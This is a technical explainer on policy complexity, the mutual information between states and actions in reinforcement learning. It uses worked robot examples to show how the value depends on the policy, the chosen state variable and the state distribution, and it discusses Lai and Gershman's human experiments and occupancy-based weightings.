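# How the mutual information between states and actions depends on the state variable and on the states a policy visits

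## What the mutual information between states and actions measures

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action a in each state s, written π(a|s). A policy can depend heavily on the state, as a chess player's move depends on the board, or hardly at all, as when a machine repeats one movement all day. The mutual information between states and actions, written I(S;A), measures the strength of this dependence. It is the average number of bits by which knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the action. Psychologists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers call it policy complexity, and they take a low value as a sign that a person, an animal or a trained program behaves simply.

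The mutual information between states and actions depends on the policy π, the choice of state variable, and how often each state occurs.

### Entropy, divergence and a robot with a lamp

A robot drives down a corridor towards a lamp. It turns left if the lamp is red and right if it is green, and each colour comes up half the time. The states are the two colours and the actions are the two turns.

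Write d(s) for the weight of state s, here one half for each colour. The overall frequency of an action, across all states, is then

p(a) = Σₛ d(s) π(a|s).

This is the marginal action distribution. The robot turns left half the time and right half the time. Entropy measures how unpredictable a distribution like this is:

H(A) = −Σₐ p(a) log₂ p(a),

where an action of probability zero adds nothing. Entropy is 0 when one outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, log₂ n, when n outcomes are equally likely. For the robot it is 1 bit: someone who cannot see the lamp is as unsure of the next turn as of a coin toss.

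Someone who can see the lamp is in a better position. The conditional entropy H(A|S) is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the state is known, averaged over states with the weights d(s). Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(S;A) = H(A) − H(A|S).

The obedient robot leaves no uncertainty once the colour is known, so its policy complexity is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

Now suppose the robot follows the lamp only 90% of the time and makes the wrong turn otherwise. Left and right are still equally frequent overall, so H(A) is still 1 bit. Given the colour, the remaining entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits, so policy complexity falls to 0.531 bits. One wrong turn in ten removes nearly half the information because an observer who sees the lamp is now somewhat unsure about every turn, including the nine in ten that are correct.

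The same number comes out of a second calculation, which is often the more useful one because it goes state by state. The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two distributions p and q over the same outcomes:

D(p‖q) = Σₓ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)].

Tishby and Polani, in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, explain it as a difference in code length: the extra bits per outcome that one pays for designing a code around q when the outcomes really follow p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. Put the policy's behaviour in one state in the place of p and the marginal action distribution in the place of q, and the result is the per-state information cost, D(π(·|s)‖p). Policy complexity is its average:

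I(S;A) = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ π(a|s) log₂ [π(a|s)/p(a)].

For the 90% robot on red, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π(a|s) and p(a) is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531 bits. The divergence is the same for green, so the average over the two states is also 0.531 bits. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, measure each choice separately by the logarithm of π(a|s)/p(a). This is 0.848 bits for a correct turn and −2.322 bits for a wrong one. The value can be negative for a single choice, but its average within a state cannot.

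All three inputs appear in the last formula. The policy π appears directly. The choice of state description determines the values that s takes in the sum. The state distribution d appears both as the weight on each state and inside p(a), so a change in how often one state occurs can change the contribution of every other state.

Researchers choose these inputs differently. Tishby and Polani start with separate variables for the world and the agent's sensors, then merge them into one variable S and treat the agent as if it saw everything. The 2016 thesis *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* instead measures the information between observation and action, because its agents see only part of the world. In *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022)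 find that some works weight states by a distribution fixed in advance, while others use the states the policy visits. Two papers can therefore correctly report different values for the same π.

### How low and how high the value can go

Five robots in front of the same lamp, with both colours equally likely, mark out the scale.

| Robot | Entropy of the turns (bits) | Entropy once the colour is known (bits) | Policy complexity (bits) |
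|---|---|---|---|
| Always turns left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Obeys the lamp 90% of the time | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| Always obeys | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always does the opposite | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Policy complexity is zero exactly when the action probabilities are the same in every state that has positive weight. The robot that always turns left and the one that tosses a coin both have zero policy complexity, although the first is perfectly predictable and the second is as unpredictable as two actions allow. A low value is therefore not evidence of orderly behaviour. The robot that always disobeys has the same policy complexity as the one that always obeys, because the formula does not include reward, so a high value is not evidence of competence.

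I(S;A) is at most H(A), which is at most log₂ of the number of actions. I(S;A) equals H(A) when the policy is deterministic, meaning that each state always leads to the same action. *Dopaminergic Balance between Reward Maximization and Policy Complexity* (Parush, Tishby and Bergman, 2011) gives log₂ of the number of actions as the value for any policy that fixes the action from the state, but this is right only if the policy uses all the actions equally often. The robot that always turns left has a deterministic policy, for example, but its I(S;A) is zero.

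Lai and Gershman use an example task with three states and three actions. Two of the states share one correct action, and the third state has its own. If the states are equally frequent, a policy that is always correct uses its two actions with frequencies 2/3 and 1/3, and its complexity is 0.918 bits. If each state had a different correct action, the complexity would be log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. The 0.918 bits is the average over the three states of 0.585 bits in each of the two that share an action and 1.585 bits in the third, where the policy's action probabilities differ most from its overall action frequencies.

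The mutual information also cannot exceed the entropy of the states, H(S), because it is symmetric, so the actions carry as much information about the states as the states carry about the actions. Parush and colleagues define the complexity of a policy as the length of the state representation it requires, which they estimate by how much of the state one could recover from the actions. In their example, an agent faces four equally likely states and has two actions. A policy that assigns one action to two of the states and the other action to the remaining two has a complexity of 1 bit. Identifying the exact state would take 2 bits, but choosing the action requires only knowing which pair the state belongs to.

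When there are finitely many states, the KL divergence between each state's action distribution and the overall action frequencies is also bounded. A state of weight d(s) contributes d(s)π(a|s) to the frequency of each action, so its divergence is at most log₂(1/d(s)). This bound doesn't apply to continuous states and actions, where the mutual information can be infinite.

### The policy as a channel

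In Claude Shannon's communication theory, a channel is a table giving the probability of each output for each input. A policy π(a|s) is such a table, with states as inputs and actions as outputs. *The Reward-Complexity Trade-off in Schizophrenia* (Gershman and Lai, 2021) therefore interprets I(S;A) as a rate, the average number of bits needed to encode the policy with arbitrarily small error.

Suppose the robot is blind and a colleague who sees the lamp sends it instructions by wire. She needs 1,000 bits for the robot to match the lamp on every one of 1,000 turns. If the robot only has to match it 90% of the time, she can code long runs of turns together and send about 531 bits.

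Rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with imperfect copies, asks for the smallest mutual information that keeps the average error below a chosen level. The source of inputs stays fixed and one looks for the best channel. (Channel capacity is the answer to the reverse problem, in which the channel stays fixed and one looks for the inputs that make the mutual information largest.) Replace low error with high reward and the problem becomes one about behaviour: find the policy with the highest expected reward among those with I(S;A) no greater than some limit C. The solution has the form

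π*(a|s) ∝ p*(a) exp[βQ(s,a)],

where Q(s,a) is the expected reward for action a in state s, p* is the marginal action distribution of the solution itself, and β is a number that rises as the limit loosens. With a small β the policy mostly repeats its most frequent actions, and with a large β it follows the reward. Since p* depends on π* and π* on p*, the standard method, the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, updates each in turn until they settle.

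Suppose the robot in the lamp example gets a reward of 1 for a correct turn and 0 for a wrong one. Under the formula, it obeys the lamp with probability e^β/(1 + e^β), which is 0.9 when β is about 2.2. So no robot limited to 0.531 bits per turn can turn correctly more than 90% of the time.

Arumugam and colleagues point out that the analogy is not exact once actions have later consequences. Q changes when the policy changes, and if the weights d come from the states that the policy visits, the source changes too. In ordinary rate-distortion theory, both are fixed. The term "capacity" can also be confusing, because psychologists usually use it for the limit C on what a person or animal can manage, whereas the capacity of a particular policy is the largest I(S;A) it can have under any state distribution.

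### Uses, and what "simple" means here

In psychology the framework is called policy compression, and its main prediction is that people whose policy complexity is limited will favour the actions they already take most often. Lai and Gershman tested this with 200 online participants who learned which of three keys to press for each of several images. The participants did favour their more frequent responses, and their policy complexity fell under time pressure. Gershman and Lai had earlier compared 49 people with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder with 36 healthy controls on a similar learning task. The patients had lower policy complexity on average, but both groups appeared to lie on the same empirical curve of reward against complexity. (The plots give complexity in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.) *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses* (Gershman and Lak, 2024) reports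 that animals performed near-optimally on a perceptual task, given the complexity of their policies.

Machine-learning researchers use the same quantity as a regularizer, a penalty that they add to the training objective. Leibfried and Grau-Moya (2019), in *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning*, contrast it with the more common entropy regularizer, which penalizes a policy for departing from a uniform choice among actions. For the always-left robot, the penalty is 1 bit per turn if the reference distribution is uniform and zero if it is the robot's own marginal action distribution. The average divergence from any reference q exceeds I(S;A) by D(p‖q), where p is the marginal, so a poor estimate of the marginal makes a policy look more complex than it is. Leibfried and Grau-Moya's algorithm did about as well as other methods of the time on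 simulated robots and beat one leading method, soft actor-critic, on a four-legged walker.

Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, penalize mutual information during training and also use it to describe the trained agent, equating low values with "simple, state-insensitive behavior". They trained agents on two small grid worlds, one with holes in the ice and one with a cliff edge, and varied the strength of the penalty. Agents with a heavier penalty had lower mutual information and collected less reward. When the maps were then repeatedly altered, these agents lost less performance at each switch but ended up at a lower level. This gives some reason to care about mutual information outside psychology, since when a policy uses little of the state, less of it has to be unlearned when details of the environment change. However,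 the evidence comes from two toy environments, and the reaction times that Wu and Sims derive from the per-state cost are simulated.

"Simple" also has a narrow meaning here. Gershman and Lai describe policy complexity as the memory needed to specify a policy, with a look-up table as the high-memory case, but I(S;A) measures bits per decision, not the size of the table. Suppose the lamp can show 1,024 equally likely shades of grey, and the robot turns left for exactly half of them. Policy complexity is 1 bit whichever half that is. The robot can implement the rule with a single threshold if it turns left for the 512 darkest shades, but it needs something close to a full list if the 512 shades are scattered at random.

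Two other quantities have similar names and could be confused with this one. *Policy Information Capacity* (Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues, 2021) proposes a quantity of the same name, the mutual information between a policy's parameters and the total reward of an episode, taken over many randomly drawn policies. Both that paper and *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks* (2026) treat it as a measure of how easy a task is. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) computes the information that an optimal policy carries about the environment it is optimal for. Under a uniform prior over environments, this is exactly n log₂ m bits for n states and m actions, or 2 bits for two states and two actions, however often each state occurs.

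## The same policy under different state distributions

Changing how often each state occurs can change I(S;A), even when the policy stays the same. The lamp's colour can be read perfectly from the obedient robot's turns, so the robot's policy complexity equals the entropy of the lamp's colour. This entropy is 1 bit when the colours are equally likely and less when one is more common. The policy complexity of the robot that obeys only 90% of the time is lower when the colours are equally likely, and it also falls as one colour becomes more common.

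| Share of red | Always obeys (bits) | Obeys 90% of the time (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.531 |
| 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.211 |
| 0.99 | 0.081 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

When the lamp is red half the time, the 90% robot has a complexity of 0.531 bits, which is more than the obedient robot's 0.469 bits when the lamp is red nine times in ten. Someone who saw only these two numbers would probably conclude that the 90% robot responds more closely to the lamp, even though both robots have the same rule and the 90% robot breaks it one time in ten.

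When the lamp is always red, both values are zero. The obedient robot would still turn right if a green light came on, but green has no weight in the average, so the robot's response to it doesn't affect the result. Rare states have little effect too. Suppose a delivery robot stops only when somebody is standing in its way, which happens 0.1% of the time, and otherwise drives on. Its policy complexity is 0.011 bits, compared with zero for a robot that never stops.

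The per-state information also changes. When red has probability 0.9, the obedient robot turns left 90% of the time, so its per-state information is log₂(1/0.9) = 0.152 bits on red and log₂(1/0.1) = 3.322 bits on green. Both were 1 bit with the even lamp. The robot still does the same thing on each colour, but the marginal action distribution has shifted towards left. This marginal depends on the policy in every state, so when Leibfried and Grau-Moya train with a mutual-information penalty, they cannot update each state's value independently the way ordinary value iteration does. The standard convergence proofs therefore do not apply directly.

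### Concavity in the state distribution

Write I_d for the mutual information under the state distribution d, with π fixed. The entropy form of the definition is

I_d = H(p) − Σₛ d(s) H(π(·|s)),

where p is the marginal action distribution under d. *Efficient Approximation of Channel Capacities* (2014) uses this form because it separates the two ways in which d matters. The sum is linear in d, since the entropy of the policy's behaviour in a given state does not depend on how often that state occurs. Only H(p) is curved.

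A function is concave if its value at a mixture of two points is at least the same mixture of its two values. To see that I_d is concave, mix two state distributions, d with weight λ and d′ with weight 1 − λ. The marginals p and p′ mix in the same proportions, because each is a weighted sum of the same π(·|s). Entropy is concave: learning which of two distributions a draw came from cannot raise the uncertainty about it on average, so the mixture has at least the average entropy of its parts. Subtracting a linear term leaves the inequality intact, and therefore

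I_mix ≥ λ I_d + (1 − λ) I_d′.

So along any straight line between two state distributions, the mutual information can rise and then fall, but it cannot dip in the middle. For the obedient robot, it is 0 when the lamp is always red, peaks at the policy's channel capacity of 1 bit, and returns to 0 when the lamp is always green. For the coin-tossing robot, it is always 0.

Mixing policies while the state distribution stays fixed gives a complexity no higher than the average of theirs, whereas mixing state distributions under a fixed policy gives at least the average. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare prove that mutual information is convex in the channel (here, the policy) for a fixed input distribution (the state distribution), and concave in the input distribution for a fixed channel. When the lamp shows each colour half the time, for example, the robot that always obeys and the robot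 that always does the opposite each have a complexity of 1 bit. A robot that tosses a coin before every turn to decide which of them to imitate turns left half the time on either colour, so its complexity is 0.

### How much the value changes

Concavity gives a direction but not an amount. For the amount, recall that the policy's average divergence from any reference distribution q exceeds the mutual information by D(p‖q):

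Σₛ d(s) D(π(·|s)‖q) = I_d + D(p‖q).

Now let q be p′, the marginal under the other state distribution d′. This gives I_d as the average cost measured against the old marginal, minus D(p‖p′). Under d′ itself the correction vanishes, so I_d′ = Σₛ d′(s) D(π(·|s)‖p′). Subtracting one from the other,

I_d − I_d′ = Σₛ [d(s) − d′(s)] D(π(·|s)‖p′) − D(p‖p′).

The sum over states is the change predicted by reweighting the old per-state terms. D(p‖p′) corrects for the shift in the action marginal. Since it is never negative, the prediction is too high unless the marginal does not change, in which case it is exact.

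Suppose the probability of a red lamp rises from 0.5 to 0.9 for the obedient robot, which takes a different action for each colour. When the colours are equally likely, the action distribution for each colour diverges from the overall action distribution by 1 bit, so reweighting the colours contributes 0.4 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0. The new overall action distribution (0.9, 0.1) diverges from the old one (0.5, 0.5) by 0.531 bits, and subtracting this lowers the mutual information from 1 bit to 0.469 bits. If the probability of red instead falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the initial divergences are 0.152 bits for red and 3.322 bits for green. Moving 0.4 of the probability from red to green contributes 0.4 × (3.322 − 0.152) = 1.268 bits, and subtracting the 0.737-bit divergence of the new overall action distribution from the old one leaves an increase of 0.531 bits.

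The correction matters less for small shifts because it shrinks with the square of the shift, while the reweighting shrinks in proportion to it. If the probability of red drops from 0.9 to 0.89, reweighting the states' old KL divergences from the overall action distribution gives a rise of 0.0317 bits, and the true rise is 0.0309. So moving a little weight from one state to another changes the mutual information by roughly that weight times the difference between their divergences. Policy complexity therefore goes up when the states in which the policy does something unusual become more common.

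Equally frequent states need not give the highest mutual information. In the previous section's example, two of three equally frequent states share an action. The mutual information is 0.918 bits, and the action distributions in the three states diverge from the marginal action distribution by 0.585, 0.585 and 1.585 bits. If the third state's frequency rises to one half and the others fall to one quarter each, the reweighting adds 0.167 bits and the correction for the new marginal subtracts 0.085. The mutual information is then 1 bit, the maximum for two actions.

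The formula fails if the policy uses an action under d that it never used under d′. If the lamp is always red under d′, the old marginal gives right turns probability zero, so the term for green and the correction are both infinite. The change in mutual information is still finite, but one has to calculate the mutual information under d and d′ separately and subtract.

### Pooling several environments

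Suppose a robot with one policy works in several environments, and a fraction w(e) of its turns takes place in environment e. Each environment has its own state distribution and its own value Iₑ. If one pools all the turns and computes the mutual information once, the result is

I(S;A) = Σₑ w(e) Iₑ + I(E;A),

where I(E;A) is the information that the action carries about which environment the robot is in.

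The proof expands I(E,S;A), the information that an action carries about the environment and the state together, in two ways. One expansion is I(E;A) + Σₑ w(e) Iₑ, where the sum is the average information about the state within each environment. The other is just I(S;A), because the action depends on the environment only through the state. The mutual information for the mixture, I(S;A), therefore exceeds the average by I(E;A), which is never negative. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes use the same argument as one of their proofs of concavity.

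The obedient robot spends half its time in each of two rooms, one with a lamp that is always red and the other with a lamp that is always green. It repeats a single turn in each room, so the complexity within each room is 0 bits. The complexity pooled over both rooms is 1 bit, all of which comes from I(E;A), because the robot turns left only in the red room. If the lamp is instead red 90% of the time in one room and 10% in the other, the complexity within each room is 0.469 bits, I(E;A) is 0.531 bits, and the pooled complexity is again 1 bit.

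Pooling adds information only if the action frequencies differ between environments. If the robot turns left equally often in both rooms, pooling adds nothing, even if the rooms have entirely different lamps, colours and furniture. The added information is at most the entropy of E, so it cannot exceed 1 bit for two environments or log₂ k bits for k environments. It can still be the whole of the pooled value, as in the first pair of rooms. For the same robot, a researcher who averages over environments can correctly report 0 bits while one who pools the data correctly reports 1 bit.

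The rule holds only if the policy is the same function of S everywhere. If the robot turns left on red in one room and right on red in the other, an observer who knows the colour can still learn something about the action from the room. One then has to subtract that information, I(E;A|S), from the right-hand side.

### Rankings can reverse

Changing d can also change which of two policies has the higher complexity, because it affects each policy differently. In an example with three states, the policy LRR turns left in state 1 and right in states 2 and 3, while the policy LLR turns left in states 1 and 2 and right in state 3.

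| State distribution | LRR (bits) | LLR (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| ½, ½, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.1 | 0.993 | 0.469 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.918 | 0.918 |
| 0.1, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.469 | 0.993 |
| 0, ½, ½ | 0 | 1 |

When only states 1 and 2 occur, LRR takes different actions in them and LLR takes the same action in both. When only states 2 and 3 occur, the reverse is true. The ranking by complexity also reverses when all three states occur, as the rows with weights of 0.1 show. The complexity of LRR depends only on the weight of state 1, and the complexity of LLR only on the weight of state 3. The policy whose relevant weight is closer to one half is more complex, so the two cannot be ranked without specifying the state distribution.

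For some pairs of policies, the ranking by mutual information holds under every state distribution. *Comparison of Channels* (2016) describes an ordering due to Körner and Marton, in which one channel is "more capable" than another if its mutual information is at least as high for every input distribution. The obedient robot is more capable than the 90% robot in this sense, because flipping one in ten of its turns at random produces the 90% robot's turns, and random flips cannot add information about the lamp. The obedient robot's value is therefore at least as high in every row of the lamp table, and the 90% robot had the higher value above only because the two had different lamps. Neither LRR nor LLR is more capable than the other.

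*A Quantitative Version of More Capable Channel Comparison* (2024) turns the yes-or-no ordering into a distance η, the number of bits one would have to add to a channel's mutual information so that it never falls below the other's for any input distribution. For the 90% robot against the obedient one, η is 0.469 bits, and the gap is that large only when the colours are equally likely. Between LRR and LLR, η is 1 bit in both directions, the maximum for two policies with two actions.

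Suppose an observer sees the robot's action and has to make a decision that depends on the state. *Orders between channels and implications for partial information decomposition* (2023) notes that the more capable of two channels gives such an observer more information under every state distribution, but does not guarantee better decisions. That guarantee requires a stronger relation, degradation, in which one can produce one policy's actions by adding noise to the other's. The two lamp robots satisfy this stronger relation.

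### Lai and Gershman's state-frequency experiment

Everything above assumes a fixed policy, but people may change their policy when the distribution of states changes. One of the tasks that Lai and Gershman gave their 200 participants shows how hard it is to interpret the mutual information when that happens.

The task had two conditions, both with three images and the same reward scheme. Each image had its own best key, which was the most likely to give a reward, and two worse keys that were equally likely to give one. In the control condition, each image appeared 30 times. In the other condition, one image, chosen at random, appeared 90 times and the other two appeared 30 times each, so the frequencies were 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The order of the conditions was random.

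A participant who always pressed the best key for each image would have a policy complexity of log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits in the control condition and 1.371 bits in the skewed one. Less consistent policies also have lower complexity in the skewed condition. A participant who pressed the correct key 80% of the time and divided the errors evenly would have a policy complexity of 0.663 bits with equal frequencies and 0.557 bits with skewed ones.

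Lai and Gershman's model also predicts that people will earn more reward in the skewed condition at the same complexity. The reason is easiest to see at zero complexity. If the best key always gave a reward and the others never did (a simplification, since the experiment used probabilities), a person who ignored the images and kept pressing one key would be right a third of the time in the control condition. In the skewed condition, they would be right 60% of the time if they picked the key for the common image. Both policies have zero complexity, so the best attainable reward for a given complexity depends on the state distribution as well as on the rewards. Liu and Gershman (2025), in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, compute the curve of best attainable reward against complexity for a task with six equally likely states, each with its own best action.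 The curve ends at log₂ 6 = 2.585 bits. If one of those states came up half the time and the others a tenth of the time each, it would end at 2.161 bits.

The participants' measured complexity did not differ significantly between the conditions (t(199) = −0.829, p = 0.408), while their average reward was higher in the skewed one (t(199) = −4.853, p < 0.001, Cohen's d = −0.343; negative signs mean higher values in the skewed condition). The non-significant result does not show that complexity was equal, but with 200 participants the estimate is fairly precise. The effect size for complexity was −0.059, with an approximate 95% interval from a fall of 0.08 standard deviations in the skewed condition to a rise of 0.20. A sizeable average fall, as a fixed policy would produce, looks unlikely, although converting the interval into bits would require the spread of the individual differences.

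So the unchanged mutual information is, if anything, evidence that people's policies changed. Lai and Gershman's other measures support this. The randomness of choices given the image, H(A|S), was lower in the skewed condition (d = 0.399), and responses were faster (d = 0.356). A lower H(A|S) with the same mutual information means that H(A) fell by about as much. Skewed images lead to skewed key presses, which lower H(A) and so reduce the mutual information, but more consistent responses offset that reduction. The imaginary participant who was right 80% of the time would only need to be right 84% of the time in the skewed condition to get back to 0.663 bits.

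The kinds of errors people made also changed. When shown one of the two rarer images, they preferred the key that was correct for the common image over the other wrong key, although both had the same chance of reward. The effect was small (d = 0.250 for one rare image and 0.154 for the other) and did not appear in the control condition. Policy compression predicts this bias toward frequent actions. Lai and Gershman found that, among participants with low complexity, those with a stronger bias also gained more reward from the skewed frequencies (r = 0.322). They found no such correlation among the other participants.

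Lai and Gershman interpret the results as compression, in which people have a roughly constant limit on policy complexity and the skewed frequencies let them earn more reward within it. Practice could also explain part of the pattern. The skewed condition had 150 trials and the control condition 90, and all 60 extra trials showed the common image. Anyone who learns gradually will respond more accurately to an image on its ninetieth appearance than on its thirtieth, and this alone would make choices less random and raise the average reward. The bias towards the common image's key is harder to explain by practice with the rare images, because Lai and Gershman deliberately showed each of those 30 times in both conditions. The bias is small, but for this reason it is better evidence for compression than the equality of the two complexity values.

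The unequal trial counts also affect the complexity estimates. Lai and Gershman computed one value per person and condition from all the trials, including the early ones in which people were still guessing. This value is the complexity of the average policy over the course of learning, and it tends to be lower than the average of the complexities at each stage because mutual information is convex in the policy. In the longer condition, a larger share of the trials comes after people have stopped guessing, at least for the common image.

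Sampling error also depends on the number of trials. If observed frequencies are put directly into the formula, chance patterns make the estimate too high by roughly (3 − 1)(3 − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits for N trials with three images and three keys. This is 0.032 bits for 90 trials and 0.019 for 150. Lai and Gershman instead used the Hutter estimator, which averages the mutual information over the joint distributions that could have produced the data, starting from a symmetric prior. The prior's influence also fades as trials accumulate, so identical behaviour could give slightly different estimates in the two conditions. The difference is probably small compared with the 0.214-bit fall in mutual information under the perfect policy, but most participants were far from perfect, and their expected fall is smaller.

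A further calculation on the same data could separate the effect of the image frequencies from the effect of behaviour. It would use each person's response probabilities from the control condition, weight the images 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and recompute I(S;A), averaging over which image gets the large weight. The recomputed value would differ from the control value only because of the state distribution. Any difference between the recomputed value and the value measured in the skewed condition would come from changes in the policy and differences in estimation error.

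## Which states count as visited, and how the policy changes them

In the examples so far, the state distribution d came from outside, either from a lamp or from an experimenter who chose how often to show each image. A robot that moves around produces its own d, because its actions determine which states it visits next. We can weight those states in several ways, which can give very different complexities for the same policy.

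Suppose a robot starts at one end of a corridor of nine cells and takes the action "forward" in each. It then comes to a junction, where a lamp is red or green with equal probability. The robot turns left on red and right on green, reaches the goal and stops. It has 11 states in which to decide: the nine cells, and the junction with each colour of lamp. Since the policy is deterministic, its complexity is the entropy of its actions. If the two junction states have equal weight and w is their total, then

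I(S;A) = h(w) + w, with h(w) = −w log₂ w − (1 − w) log₂(1 − w).

Here h(w) is the uncertainty about whether the robot is turning. When it turns, there is one more bit of uncertainty about the direction, which adds w bits on average. So the complexity depends only on the weight d gives to the junction.

| State distribution | Weight on the junction | Policy complexity (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary, if the robot waits at the goal for ever | 0 | 0 |
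| Discounted occupancy, discount 0.9 | 0.059 | 0.385 |
| Replay memory, half of it from an untrained robot | 0.076 | 0.465 |
| Average over the episode | 0.100 | 0.569 |
| Uniform over the 11 states | 0.182 | 0.866 |
| "Live" distribution, uniform starts | 0.357 | 1.297 |

### Where the weights come from

Write Pr(sₜ = s) for the probability that the robot is in state s at step t, counting from zero. The simplest occupancy distribution averages this over an episode of T decisions:

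d(s) = (1/T) Σₜ Pr(sₜ = s), with t running from 0 to T − 1.

This is the average number of bits per decision. One of the robot's ten decisions happens at the junction, so w is 0.1 and the complexity is 0.569 bits. Leibfried and Grau-Moya start from the same sum but don't divide by T, so their penalty is the total for the whole episode, here 5.69 bits. In a corridor of 19 cells, the average falls to 0.336 bits per decision, while the total rises to 6.73 bits.

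Reinforcement learning usually makes later rewards count less, by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ for some discount γ below 1. The discounted occupancy applies the same factor to states:

d(s) ∝ Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s).

In *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Roy Fox treats the discount as a chance of 1 − γ that the process ends after each step. Discounted occupancy then gives the bits per decision when runs can end after any step. With γ = 0.9, only 39% of runs reach the lamp, so the value is only 0.385 bits. With γ = 0.99, it is 0.550 bits.

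Both discounted values exclude the goal state. If the robot keeps choosing a fourth action, "wait", once it has arrived, and those steps count too, the value for γ = 0.9 is 1.184 bits. This is about three times the value without the goal, because an observer can now also tell from the action whether the robot is still on its way.

A stationary distribution is one that a further step leaves unchanged:

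d(s′) = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ π(a|s) P(s′|s,a),

where P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. It describes the long run, after the starting point has stopped mattering. If the robot waits at the goal for ever, all the weight ends up on one state with one action, and the complexity is 0 bits. If someone carries the robot back to the start after every run, and the trip back doesn't count as a decision, the value is 0.569 bits again. Fox points out that a stationary distribution need not exist or be unique. When there are several, the starting state decides which one the process reaches, so one policy in one environment can have several long-run complexities.

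Uniform weights, d(s) = 1/|S| for |S| states, can be set without running the policy. Using them treats the policy as a look-up table in which every row counts equally. The drawback is that states the robot never enters count as much as those it enters on every run.

Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues (2021), in *A space of goals*, wanted weights that follow the robot's behaviour but ignore the time after it has arrived. They call the result the live distribution. Let uᵢ be the probability of starting in state i, nᵢ(s) the expected number of visits to s before the goal, and lᵢ the expected number of decisions on the way. Then

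d(s) = Σᵢ uᵢ nᵢ(s)/lᵢ.

The state distribution gives the probability of finding the robot in each state at a random moment of a random journey, before it reaches the goal. Archer and colleagues let the journey start in any non-goal state with equal probability. A robot that starts in the first cell of the corridor makes a tenth of its decisions at the junction, one that starts in the last cell makes half of them there, and one that starts at the junction makes all of them there. The average share over all 11 starts is 0.357, and the complexity is 1.297 bits.

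The value is high because of where the robot starts. If the robot always begins in the first cell, the live distribution is the average over the episode. The formula also gives every start equal weight, however short the journey. Pooling all 56 decisions from the 11 journeys instead would place 11 of them at the junction and give a complexity of 0.911 bits.

Many training algorithms keep a replay memory, a store of past steps from which they draw samples. A state's weight is then its share of the store. Leibfried and Grau-Moya note that algorithms that train a policy together with an estimate of its value take averages over either a replay memory or the stationary distribution. With a replay memory, many of the states in the average may come from policies that the robot has since abandoned.

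Suppose half the stored steps come from an untrained robot that chose among the three actions at random and stayed put whenever it hit a wall. It needed about three tries to leave each corridor cell, so only 5.3% of its steps were at the junction. In the mixed memory, w is 0.076 and the trained policy has a complexity of 0.465 bits. This calculation takes the states from the memory and the actions from the trained policy. Using the stored actions instead gives 0.095 bits, the complexity of a blend of the trained and untrained policies.

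Another option is to use a separate distribution for each time step, as in *Transfer-Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2017), which can also condition the action frequencies on the last few actions. In the corridor, a separate calculation for each step gives 0 bits for the first nine decisions and 1 bit for the tenth, an average of 0.1 bits. This is 0.469 bits less than the 0.569 bits obtained by pooling the time steps. By the pooling rule of the previous section, with time steps in place of environments, the difference is the information that an action carries about the time step. So less than a fifth of the robot's complexity over an episode reflects the lamp, and the rest reflects how far along the corridor it is.

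### Five published measures and their reference distributions

Archer and colleagues compare their measure with earlier ones, all of which penalize an agent for the information in a sequence of decisions. The measures differ mainly in the prior (the reference distribution with which the agent's actions are compared) and in the state distribution used to define that prior.

| Measure | Prior over actions | State distribution behind the prior | What it adds up |
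|---|---|---|---|
| Information-to-go | Marginal action distribution | Uniform | Decisions after the first, plus the environment's responses |
| Control information | Uniform | None needed | Future decisions |
| Discounted Information | Marginal action distribution | Fixed in advance (uniform) | Future decisions, discounted |
| Mutual Information Regularisation | Marginal action distribution | Discounted distribution of visited states | Future decisions, discounted |
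| Decision Information | Marginal action distribution | Live | All decisions up to the goal, undiscounted |

Archer and colleagues object to a uniform prior over actions because it penalizes habits that need no information about the state, such as the robot's habit of always going left. They object to a uniform distribution over states because some cells lie on hardly any routes, while others, such as those near the goal, lie on many.

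Decision Information, their own measure, adds up the logarithm of π(a|s)/p(a) over all the decisions from a given state to the goal, with p(a) computed from the live distribution. It is therefore a total per journey, and its value depends on the starting state. For the corridor robot starting in the first cell, it is 8.22 bits. The episode total above was 5.69 bits because its reference was the action frequencies of that journey alone. The live distribution includes journeys that start near the lamp, which makes "forward" less common in the reference, so each "forward" step adds more bits.

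Archer and colleagues use a square gridworld of 25 cells, in which the agent moves up, down, left or right. In one case, the goal is halfway between the centre and the lower right corner. The cells directly above and below the goal are each one move away from it, but Decision Information is 1.35 bits for the cell above and 3.22 bits for the cell below. Most of the grid lies above or to the left of this goal, so the agent usually moves down or right and rarely moves up.

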